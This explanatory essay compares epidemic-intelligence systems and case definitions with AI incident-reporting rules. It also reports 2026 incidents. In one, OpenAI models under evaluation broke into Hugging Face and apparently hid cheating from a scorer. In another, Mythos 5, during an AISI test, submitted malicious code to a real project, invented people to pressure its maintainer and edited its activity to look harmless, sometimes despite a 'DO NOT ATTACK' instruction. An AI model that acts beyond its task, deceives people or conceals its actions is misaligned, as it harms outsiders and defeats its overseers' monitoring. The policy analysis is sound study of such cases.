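To measure false reports, researchers have to examine everything a network picks up. *Evaluation of Epidemic Intelligence Systems Integrated in the Early Alerting and Reporting* (Barboza, Vaillant and colleagues, 2013) did this for H5N1 bird flu in March 2010. It tested seven systems, including ProMED, GPHIN and HealthMap, on 29 outbreaks or cases that WHO or its counterpart for animal health had confirmed.

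When the researchers searched each system's records with hindsight, they found that individual systems had picked up between 38% and 72% of the 29 events before the official report. Together, the systems had picked up 27 (93%), on average 10.2 days early, so pooling them had a clear benefit.

The results were much worse when the researchers imitated an analyst picking out real events as messages arrive. They could do this for six of the systems, which produced 788 signals that month. Each system gave timely notice of 9 to 11 of the 29 events. Depending on the system, only 3% to 24% of signals were the first timely report of a real event. For the six systems together, 21 of the 788 signals were, or about 3%.

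Many of the other 767 were duplicates, or reports of real cases that arrived after the official announcement, and most were not false rumours. Someone still had to read them. The seven systems produced an average of 37 signals a day about a single disease, and a health agency has to watch for all diseases.

Even an accurate screening system produces many false alarms when real outbreaks are rare. Suppose 10,000 signals arrive and 1% of them, or 100, are real. A system with 90% sensitivity flags 90 of the real ones. If its specificity is 95%, it correctly dismisses 95% of the 9,900 signals that are not real and wrongly flags the other 495.

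| | Real | Not real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as an alert | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Dismissed | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| All signals | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alerts are real, so the positive predictive value is about 15%. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would increase it only to 17%, or 100 of 595 alerts. Raising the specificity to 99% instead would cut the false alerts from 495 to 99 and increase it to 48%.

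A second check can help as much as a better screen. If another team examined the 585 alerts with the same accuracy, it would pass 81 real ones and about 25 false ones, so 77% of the remaining alerts would be real. But the two stages together would miss 19 real outbreaks, compared with 10 for the first stage alone.

A second check helps only if it is independent. Two websites that repeat the same mistaken article do not confirm each other, and many networks draw on one another. *Factors Influencing Performance of Internet-Based Biosurveillance Systems Used in Epidemic Intelligence* (Barboza, Vaillant and colleagues, 2014) reports that the three mostly automated systems took between 39% and 49% of their signals from other systems in the study. For ProMED, GPHIN and Argus, which all used human moderators, the figure was about 1%.

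The six systems that Barboza and colleagues studied picked up 84 of 86 events before a weekly French government bulletin published them, and the automated systems did about as well as the moderated ones. But when each system was credited only with events it had found itself, the moderated systems detected 53% more events than the automated ones, after adjustment for factors such as language and region. The bulletin's editors also used such systems to find events and published only after verifying them, so the systems' lead over the bulletin is less impressive than it looks.

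False alarms make up a smaller share of positives when the disease is more common. *Evaluation of Early Warning, Alert and Response System for Ebola Virus Disease* covers about 194,000 alerts during an epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 2018 to 2020. Sensitivity was 84.6% and specificity 91.2%, both worse than in the invented example, but the positive predictive value was 49.4% because 9.2% of the alerts met the definition of a suspected case, compared with 1% in the example. A true positive was only a patient who met that definition, and many suspected cases turn out not to be Ebola.

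ProMED's moderators publish before verification is complete, so they sometimes have to correct themselves in public. On 4 October 2026, ProMED posted a report with a headline about a laboratory worker's death from pneumonic plague in Irkutsk, Russia. The next day, its Russian-language service reported a fatal pneumonia in the same region, under a headline that the suspicion of plague had been refuted. In such cases, readers need to know whether the refutation is based on a laboratory result or an official's statement.

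### When counting replaces reading

Google Flu Trends was an attempt to track flu through web searches instead of reports. Google's engineers began with 50 million common search terms and kept 45 whose popularity had risen and fallen with the CDC's figures for flu-like illness. From November 2008, the company used these searches to estimate current flu levels in the United States one to two weeks ahead of the CDC.

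Google's flu estimates had fitted earlier winters very closely, but in 2009 they were too low for the first wave of swine flu, which arrived outside the usual season. In the winter of 2012–13 they were about twice the CDC's figures. David Lazer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2014 that the estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. A simple projection from the CDC's figures was more accurate, even though those figures were weeks old. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

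People search for flu when they are ill, but also when it is in the news, and Google kept changing its search engine in ways that affected what people typed. The model could not distinguish these causes. AI incident databases that count press stories have a similar problem.

Ganser and colleagues found that counting news reports is also a poor way to detect flu. They looked for sudden rises in the weekly number of influenza reports in HealthMap and EIOS for 24 countries between 2013 and 2019. These rises matched 175 of 238 seasonal outbreaks (73.5%), but only 22 outbreaks (9.2% of the 238) had a matching rise within two weeks of their start. In 15 countries, the rise in EIOS reports typically came when the outbreak was more than half over. HealthMap collected few reports in 12 countries where it did not search in the official language.

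This test was hard and perhaps unfair, because journalists have little reason to report the start of an ordinary flu season, and analysts who use EIOS read the articles as well as count them. The 2003 alert about Guangzhou was a single message, which no method based on volume would have noticed.

### Two networks cut back

*The Globe and Mail* reported in 2020 that GPHIN had stopped sending international alerts in May 2019. Managers at Canada's public health agency had begun requiring analysts to get approval from senior officials before issuing an alert, and had moved some of the work to domestic matters. GPHIN's analysts noticed the reports from Wuhan around New Year 2020 and circulated them within Canada, but the Auditor General confirmed in 2021 that the network had issued no alert about the virus.

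It is hard to say how much harm this did. ProMED's post was already public, and WHO knew about the outbreak by 31 December, so a GPHIN alert might have added little that week. Fewer people may be watching the next outbreak. The approval rule also gave an informal network the main weakness of official reporting, since someone with reasons to hold back a warning could delay it.

In July 2023, the International Society for Infectious Diseases (ISID), a charity that has run ProMED since 1999, announced that the service was in "dire financial straits". ISID explained in *Important Updates to ProMED* (2023) that its usual funders now preferred to pay for specific projects because they assumed governments would cover running costs. An appeal for $1 million had raised $20,000. Governments and businesses were also copying ProMED's data in breach of its terms. ISID shut down the Twitter and RSS feeds,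 limited archive searches to the previous month, and announced paid subscriptions.

The notice was signed "the ProMED team", but many of the team had not agreed to it. On 3 August, 21 moderators and editors published an open letter on ProMED's front page, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center. The 21, more than half of the 38 who were paid, went on strike and suggested that the service find a new home. ISID's *Statement on the Future of ProMED* apologised for poor communication, admitted that stipends were late, and defended subscriptions as the only viable option. Each moderator's stipend was $7,000 a year. As the strike ended, ISID cut ties with three of its leaders, including Marjorie Pollack, who had written the COVID-19 post, according to a STAT newsletter reposted as *Breaking News* (2023).

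ProMED survived, but since April 2025 users have had to log in and choose a subscription tier, according to ProMED's *Coming Soon*. On 5 October 2026 its home page listed 21 posts for that day, in several languages, although eight were about research, mostly on antibiotic resistance. ProMED now has 30 moderators in 24 countries. Around 2019 it had 50 experts in 35 countries, according to *Changing epidemiology of Listeria monocytogenes outbreaks, sporadic cases, and recalls globally*. ISID was still asking for donations in 2026, in its *Sustaining Trusted Global Infectious Disease Networks*.

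EIOS has the advantage of WHO's backing. WHO released a new version with more AI tools in October 2025, when more than 110 countries were using the system. Software can now translate and sort far more news than GPHIN could in 1997, but it still can't find an outbreak that no one has written about.

BEACON, a newer network based at Boston University, works with HealthMap. It combines AI tools with human monitors (Davis, 2026, *Reviewing a Harrowing Year for Outbreaks That Included Ebola, Avian Influenza, Measles*). In November 2026, Nahid Bhadelia, who heads the university's centre for emerging infectious diseases, used BEACON to present preliminary evidence that a cat had infected a person with avian influenza, which would be the first known case.

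## Which AI incidents must be reported, to whom and how fast?

Companies that make general-purpose AI models have had a legal duty to report incidents only since August 2025, when part of the European Union's AI Act began to apply. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's will on 1 January 2027. All four laws put the duty on the company that built the model. The first serious test of these rules came in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

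### The two duties in the EU AI Act

Article 55 of the Act covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Their providers must report any serious incident and possible remedies to the AI Office, the European Commission unit that enforces these rules. They must do this "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission has published a template for these reports and says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

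The Act does not convert "undue delay" into days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, does. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. The time a signatory has to send its first report depends on the harm:

- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
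- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The company has twice as long to report a death as a cybersecurity breach, which allows for the time it can take to work out whether a chatbot contributed to the death.

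Article 73 covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) explains that the reports go to national authorities. The deadlines again range from 2 to 15 days. A company that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

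Only one of these duties clearly operates today. Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it depends on the rules that define a high-risk system, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those rules, until as late as December 2027 for many systems. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* omits the high-risk rules from its list of what began in August 2026: enforcement of the general-purpose duties and the bans on certain practices, along with new transparency rules.

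Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until a year later. The Hugging Face breach happened in the last month before enforcement began, when OpenAI already had a duty under the article.

### Three states and a voluntary federal process

California's law, SB 53, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report can be very short, with the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Members of the public can report incidents to the same office, which gives California a small official channel for the kind of tip that ProMED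 receives.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 set a shorter limit than California's, at 72 hours (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). Both laws define an incident essentially as California does, so they will bring in some reports sooner but add few that California would have missed.

Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly requires a company to report that its model has broken out of a test. In October 2026, a federal process began with voluntary practices from the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The month before, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to several layers of controls and audits. A company that ignores a voluntary practice breaks no law, so for now the only American reporting duties written for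 frontier models are in state law.

The table compares these rules with notification under the International Health Regulations.

| Rule | Trigger | Who reports | Deadline | Recipient | Publication | Power to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Provider of the model | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish | AI Office can demand information, test models and impose fines |
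| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk rules delayed) | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | Mainly the provider | 2 to 15 days | National authorities | No duty to publish | National authorities can investigate |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Frontier developer | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | Yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 | Limited; the attorney general can sue |
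| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Essentially the same as California | Frontier developer | 72 hours | State agency | No duty to publish each report | Limited |
| US federal practices | None in law | Companies that choose to | None in law | None in law | Voluntary | None in law |
| International Health Regulations | Event that may be an international health emergency | National government | 24 hours after assessment | WHO | WHO usually withholds it from other states until certain conditions apply | WHO can ask for verification and expects a first reply in 24 hours |

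The AI Office has stronger formal powers than WHO, which can neither fine a government nor inspect a country without its consent. But the AI rules set a higher threshold for reporting. A government must notify WHO of an event that *may* be an emergency, while the American state rules mostly require a report only after somebody is hurt.

### Who noticed the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI published a technical report on the breach on 26 August. Most of the dates below come from two accounts of that report, Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

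| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI notices early signals |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI, and on-call staff decide that the evaluation need not stop |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's models compromise Hugging Face |
| By 13 July | Hugging Face notices |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach and says it has told law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
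| 19 July | An internal monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its models were responsible, and Hugging Face learns of it |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Published accounts suggest two different dates for when Hugging Face detected the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, puts the detection "earlier this week", which most naturally means Monday 13 July. But the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Since the intrusion ended on 13 July, that would put the detection on Saturday 11 July.

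Both accounts could be right if an automatic signal appeared at the weekend and staff acted on it on Monday. Hugging Face's notice offers some support for this, because the company says it changed its alerts so that a serious one now reaches a responder within minutes on "any day of the week". Either way, Hugging Face knew by 13 July, at least six days before OpenAI's own alert.

The date OpenAI understood what had happened is also slightly uncertain. Paganini (2026), summarising *Reuters*' reporting, says that staff found the evidence in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, after reading Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI said that the Reuters story contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them. In both versions, the FBI or other law enforcement knew of the attack before OpenAI knew that it had caused the attack.

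### The breach against the 7-1-7 target

Counting from 11 July, the table measures the breach against the first two 7-1-7 limits, seven days for detection and one for notification.

| Step | Start | End | Time taken | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face detects the breach | 11 July | 11–13 July | 0–2 days | Met |
| OpenAI detects it | 11 July | 19 July | 8 days | Missed by a day |
| Hugging Face tells law enforcement | 11–13 July | By 16 July | 5 days at most | Unclear |
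| OpenAI tells Hugging Face | 19 July | 20 July | 1 day | Met, if a victim counts as an authority |

These results are better than those for most outbreaks in the five-country study of 7-1-7, and OpenAI's eight days is shorter than the 18 it took to identify H5 in the Washington patient. But software acts much faster than a virus. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, and the intrusion was over within about two days, so a seven-day limit is generous for an event of that kind.

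The result also depends heavily on the starting date. According to Forlini, OpenAI's report dates the core of the attack to 8 July, which would make OpenAI's detection time 11 days. If the event began with the signals in late May, OpenAI detected it quickly, because one of its teams saw them at the time, but notification was slow. About seven weeks passed before anyone outside the company heard, which officials in the 7-1-7 studies would call a failure to report.

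OpenAI concedes only that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to a faster response. Whether the on-call staff made a poor decision on 27 June depends on how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. Health departments have the same difficulty judging rumours.

The early response is harder to score. Public health officials have agreed on a list of actions that complete the early response to an outbreak, but no such list exists for AI incidents. By 16 July Hugging Face had fixed the weakness, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed credentials, but was still checking whether customers' data was affected. OpenAI later deactivated the research prototype involved, according to its 28 July update (OpenAI, 2026).

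If every rule in the first table had covered the breach, and the time limits had run from 20 July, when OpenAI identified its own models as the cause, New York would have required a report by 23 July, the EU's Code by 25 July and California by 4 August. OpenAI made a public disclosure on 21 July, before all three deadlines. The deadlines would not have shortened the time OpenAI took to find out what its models had done.

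Hugging Face did know, but the AI laws did not require it to report because it had not made the model. It said in its notice of 16 July that it did not know which model was behind the attack, so it could not have named the company that made it either. A laboratory that finds a notifiable virus has to report it even without knowing where the patient caught it. The AI laws place no equivalent duty on the victim of an incident, who in this case was the first to see it.

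### Why California did not count it

Californian officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara (September 2026). Arnold and Llerena had come close to predicting this in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (July 2026). Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in California's SB 53 require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. The breach injured no one and did limited financial damage.

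The fourth kind requires no injury. It occurs when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena thought it was arguable whether the first condition was met, because in July the public could not tell whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. The evidence for deception grew stronger in August, when the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis, which found that the models had worked to conceal their cheating from the test's automatic scorer. A lawyer could still argue that deceiving a scorer is different from deceiving OpenAI's monitoring. The second condition was probably met, because OpenAI had set out to measure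 hacking skill, not deception.

The last condition is the most difficult. Almost any gain in a model's ability, such as becoming able to break into a real company, adds something to the risk of catastrophe, and the law does not define how much is "material". Arnold and Llerena object that a company has to settle such questions before it is required to report to the state, when the purpose of the report is to help the state settle them. The International Health Regulations handle uncertainty better. Under Annex 2, officials assess whether an event is unusual and whether it might spread, and they can often judge both before they know the cause.

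California would not have learned much from a mandatory report anyway. SB 53 requires little more than a date and a short summary, while OpenAI's voluntary account is 37 pages long. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have the power to investigate and to specify what a report must contain. They would also set the lowest threshold for the shortest reports and narrowly define the incidents that require detailed disclosure.

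Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks its failure to cover the hack was a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI seems to agree. It had opposed the law, but in August it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Some states have meanwhile used their general legal powers. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena and that other attorneys general had asked the company to preserve its documents.

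### Why lawyers disagree about the EU duty

OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office. Lawyers disagree about whether it had to, and the answer will matter when a company would rather not report.

They disagree first about whether the breach was a "serious incident". The Act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, infringements of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta say the breach arguably involved none of these. The Commission's guidelines and the Code that OpenAI signed both count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding and the Code is voluntary.

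The other dispute is about models that are still being tested. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an analysis by Zhang Ying, points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The duties in this part of the Act, including incident reporting, apply to companies that place a model on the market. On a strict reading, a developer would not have to report a very dangerous model to the AI Office while it was still in the laboratory.

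Two models took part in the breach, which complicates the argument. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released. The other was a research prototype that OpenAI says it never intended to release, and Axios reports that the prototype was the main driver of the intrusion. The exemption fits the prototype much better than it fits Sol. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. An incident caused by a prototype alone would be a much harder case for the AI Office.

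One such dispute may already have begun. In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report about a later security incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv, too, notes that the Act is unclear about how serious an event has to be before it must be reported.

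### What the AI Office has done since

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. Huxiu reports they went to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Mätzler says providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool and channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models, so it no longer has to rely only on what developers choose to tell it.

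In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the AI Office had asked companies about security, external evaluation and how they monitor their models' use. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, links these requests to the Hugging Face breach and to an incident in which an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had decided that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) notes that lawyers disputed whether the Act covered either incident.

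Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the exemption. If so, the Commission could act without first proving that either company broke the duty to report. A fine could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the replies.

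Nearly five months after the breach, the regulator with the strongest powers was still reading answers to its questions. It could not compel answers before August, and a legal investigation takes longer than confirming an outbreak. But the AI Act has no equivalent of WHO's 24-hour limit for an urgent first answer.

### What GovAI would change

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies' own announcements and the companies that the models had breached, and that mandatory reporting contributed little. The first of the seven recommendations in GovAI's brief is to extend mandatory reporting to near misses. Under such a rule, the signals of late May and the alert of 27 June in the OpenAI case might have been reportable before the models harmed Hugging Face.

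A near-miss rule could produce many reports. A developer that runs thousands of tests will often see a model do something it should not, and if every case went to a regulator, someone would have to pick out the few that mattered, as analysts of online disease rumours do. Arnold and Llerena suggest ways to limit the burden. Companies could group minor events together in periodic reports, or file a brief notice immediately and send the details after dealing with the problem. They also suggest basing reporting requirements on how much an event teaches the government about the risks, so that companies could eventually stop reporting familiar kinds of failure.

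GovAI also wants the rules to cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. This would change more in Europe than in California. Reports under SB 53 must already state whether an incident involved internal use, so a model under test can fall within the law, and the breach fell outside it because the threshold is high. In the EU, the main doubt is whether the Act applies to a model in testing at all. Covering such breaches would therefore mean lowering the threshold in California and removing the research exemption in the EU.

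GovAI's third recommendation is an independent investigation of any sufficiently serious incident or near miss. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood and gave them about 1,300 transcripts of its agents' activity, including the models' written reasoning, which METR called an excellent precedent. But according to Forlini, OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, whereas a health department investigating an outbreak in a hospital does not let the hospital choose the dates. The period OpenAI chose leaves out the signals in May, the decision of 27 June and the week in which OpenAI had not yet realised that its models were responsible. Those events bear most on whether the company could have acted sooner, and the public has only OpenAI's own account of them.

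Other recommendations would require developers to preserve specified data, plan how they will fix the failures an incident exposes, and share the lessons with the industry. Regulators would check that developers made the fixes. GovAI also asks for more reliable ways to trace an AI agent to the company running it. If Hugging Face had been able to trace the agent that way on 13 July, it could have called OpenAI that day, a week before it learned whose models had attacked it.

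## What counts as a case when the hazard is software?

Lawyers could not agree on whether the Hugging Face breach was a "serious incident". Doctors rarely have that kind of argument about measles, because a laboratory can test a sample for the virus that defines a case. There is no such test for an AI incident, which people identify by its harm (such as an injury), the system's behaviour (such as deceiving someone) or a legal category (such as "serious").

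Health officials can count cases of a disease before anyone knows its biological cause, so the lack of such a cause does not by itself make disease surveillance a poor model for AI. A stronger objection is that measles cases all shared a cause even before anyone had identified it, while a driverless car crash and a chatbot's dangerous advice may have nothing in common except the label "AI".

### Counting SARS before anyone knew the cause

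By 19 March 2003, WHO had received reports of 264 suspected and probable SARS cases from 11 countries, according to CDC's *Outbreak of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* (2003). Nobody yet knew the cause. Laboratories in Germany and Hong Kong had seen particles resembling the family of viruses that includes measles and mumps, but the cause turned out not to be a virus from that family.

The CDC began counting SARS cases anyway. *SARS Surveillance during Emergency Public Health Response, United States, March–July 2003* (Schrag, Brooks and colleagues, 2004) gives the CDC's first case definition. A suspect case was someone with an unexplained respiratory illness, a temperature above 38°C and a sign such as a cough. The person also had to have visited an affected area, or been in close contact with someone suspected of having SARS, in the ten days before falling ill.

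The CDC expected most people who met this definition to have some other illness. About 500,000 Americans a year went to the hospital with pneumonia, and doctors never identified the germ in roughly half of them.

Health departments had reported 1,460 illnesses by the end of July, and 398 of them met the case definition for SARS. Once a test existed, laboratories confirmed the virus in 8 of those 398 patients and ruled it out in 206. The other 184 remained undetermined because nobody had collected the later blood sample needed to tell.

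Grading the cases helped, because all eight confirmed infections were among the 72 patients counted as "probable" for having signs of pneumonia. Among patients with a definite result, 17% of probable cases had the virus (8 of 47), compared with 4% of all cases (8 of 214). Eight infections are too few to prove that the grading was reliable, and Schrag and colleagues could not say how many infections surveillance had missed.

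The SARS case definition kept changing. Toronto counted as an affected area only for people who fell ill on or after 1 April, so a traveller who developed the same symptoms in late March was not a case. In July, officials decided to exclude patients whose later blood sample had tested negative. The US total fell from 418 to 211 in two days, according to CDC's *Update to SARS Case Definition Reduces US Cases by Half* (2003).

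The SARS example therefore answers the simple version of the objection but not the harder one. The CDC could remove half its cases because there was a single virus to test for, and no comparable discovery will separate real AI incidents from false ones.

### How a new definition doubled AIDS cases

Before 1993, American health departments counted people with HIV as AIDS cases mainly after they developed one of a list of illnesses. On 1 January 1993, the CDC added three illnesses to the list: tuberculosis of the lungs, recurrent pneumonia and invasive cervical cancer. It also began counting people with HIV as AIDS cases if they had fewer than 200 CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, per microlitre of blood, even if they had none of the listed illnesses.

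The table combines figures from CDC's *Impact of the Expanded AIDS Surveillance Case Definition for Adolescents and Adults* and *Trends in AIDS Diagnosis and Reporting Under the Expanded Surveillance Definition*.

| Measure | 1992 | 1993 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported cases, under the definition then in force | 49,016 | 103,500 | +111% |
| Reported cases that met the old criteria | 49,016 | 48,068 | −2% |
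| Estimated new diagnoses of the older AIDS-defining illnesses | 60,000 | 62,000 | +3% |

Reports more than doubled, while illness itself barely increased. Of the 55,432 cases that qualified only under the new criteria, 91% had a low CD4 result and none of the added illnesses. Many reports were a backlog, since doctors had diagnosed 56% of the year's cases in earlier years. Health departments reported 33,875 cases in the first quarter and 18,957 in the last, which could have been misread as a surge in illness followed by a steep decline.

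Counting only the cases that met the old criteria probably gave too low a figure, because once a doctor had reported a patient for a low CD4 count, a later illness might go unreported. The CDC instead estimated what the count would have been under the old definition by giving each newly eligible patient an expected date of illness. It based these dates on data about how long people with a given CD4 count took to develop a listed illness. The estimated median for the newly eligible patients was 19 months.

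It could do this because it knew how cases that met the new criterion went on to meet the old one. Nobody knows what share of AI near misses would otherwise have ended in harm. If a state extended its reporting law to near misses, as GovAI recommends, its count would jump, and no formula could make the new counts comparable with the old ones. The state would do better to classify the same events under both definitions for a year or two.

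### Four definitions

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compare the main proposed definitions, which differ most on whether harm must occur.

The OECD defines an AI incident as any "event, circumstance or series of events" in which AI directly or indirectly leads to harm. This includes injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" lists similar harms, but most categories require death or serious harm. California's SB 53 covers four narrow kinds of critical safety incident, only one of which can occur without harm.

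The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, has the loosest wording of the four. It accepts "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is "implicated". Its editors need not establish that the harm happened or that AI caused it.

The table shows how the wording of each definition applies to three difficult examples. The last example is a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models.

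| Definition | Chatbot encourages self-harm and the user is injured | Agent's harmful action is blocked | AISI test, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Yes, if the chatbot contributed | No | Probably not |
| EU AI Act | Yes, if it contributed and the injury is serious | No | Probably not |
| SB 53 | Probably not | Only for some deception of the developer | Probably not |
| AI Incident Database | Yes, on an allegation | Yes, if harm came close | Yes |

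### The chatbot and the blocked action

Suppose someone talks to a chatbot about self-harm in 40 conversations over three months. In several of them the chatbot encourages the idea, and the user is later injured. This fits the OECD's "series of events" well, and both the OECD and the EU accept indirect causes. But someone still has to judge whether the chatbot contributed, and a transcript cannot show what the user would have done without it. Researchers could compare injury rates among many similar users. This might show that the chatbot raises the risk, but it would rarely settle an individual case.

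If the user is never injured, the OECD and EU definitions apply only when the distress itself counts as harm to health. In California, the only plausible category is a "loss of control" that causes death or bodily injury. A chatbot that gives terrible answers in an ordinary conversation is not obviously out of its developer's control.

The definitions differ more sharply on blocked actions. AISI has described an attempt by a model under test that did no damage and leaked nothing, but could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure. The OECD and the EU would not count it, because it harmed nothing. Similarly, a vaccinated child who is exposed to measles and stays well is not a measles case, though an epidemiologist would want to know about the exposure.

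Counting every blocked action would be a mistake because companies automatically filter their models' inputs and outputs, so the count would mostly measure how much people use the product. Wei and Heim distinguish a hazard, which is a flaw in the system, from a near miss. A reporting system could reasonably leave out a routine block by a filter built for that purpose, and count an attempt that got past the intended safeguards and failed because a bystander noticed.

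### The UK test of July 2026

AISI's test came close to that. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated networks on which AI agents attempt hacking challenges. To measure what the models could do, staff had left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

In 10 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Most of the activity came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst run, the agent submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. After someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

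On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs within an hour. The institute found no real-world harm, though some actions had limited effects. It also found a faulty task prompt in some runs, which led the agent to believe wrongly that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. The faulty prompt does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went beyond the task's scope in runs with the correct instructions.

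The OECD and EU definitions require harm, so they probably exclude the test. The OECD's list includes harm to a "community", but applying that to the deceived volunteers would stretch the word. SB 53 doesn't cover the test because its deception category is limited to a model deceiving its own developer. Here the agent deceived a software maintainer, and Anthropic, which developed the model, was not running the test.

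Only the AI Incident Database's wording clearly covers an event that AISI (2026) called "a serious incident". This is a good reason to include near misses, at least when a model acts against outsiders.

Evidence from this case suggests that it would be unworkable for a law to require that the model knew its target was real. During the test, Mythos 5 wrote that the people it was targeting were simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took a summary of the run from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider. They then let the model continue in a simulation, and separately asked it about the situation.

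After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. Even when the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Investigators could disagree about whether the model "knew" the attack was out of scope, depending on whether they go by its answers or its actions. A case definition based on the submitted code and the fake accounts avoids that dispute, much as the first SARS definition relied on fever and travel.

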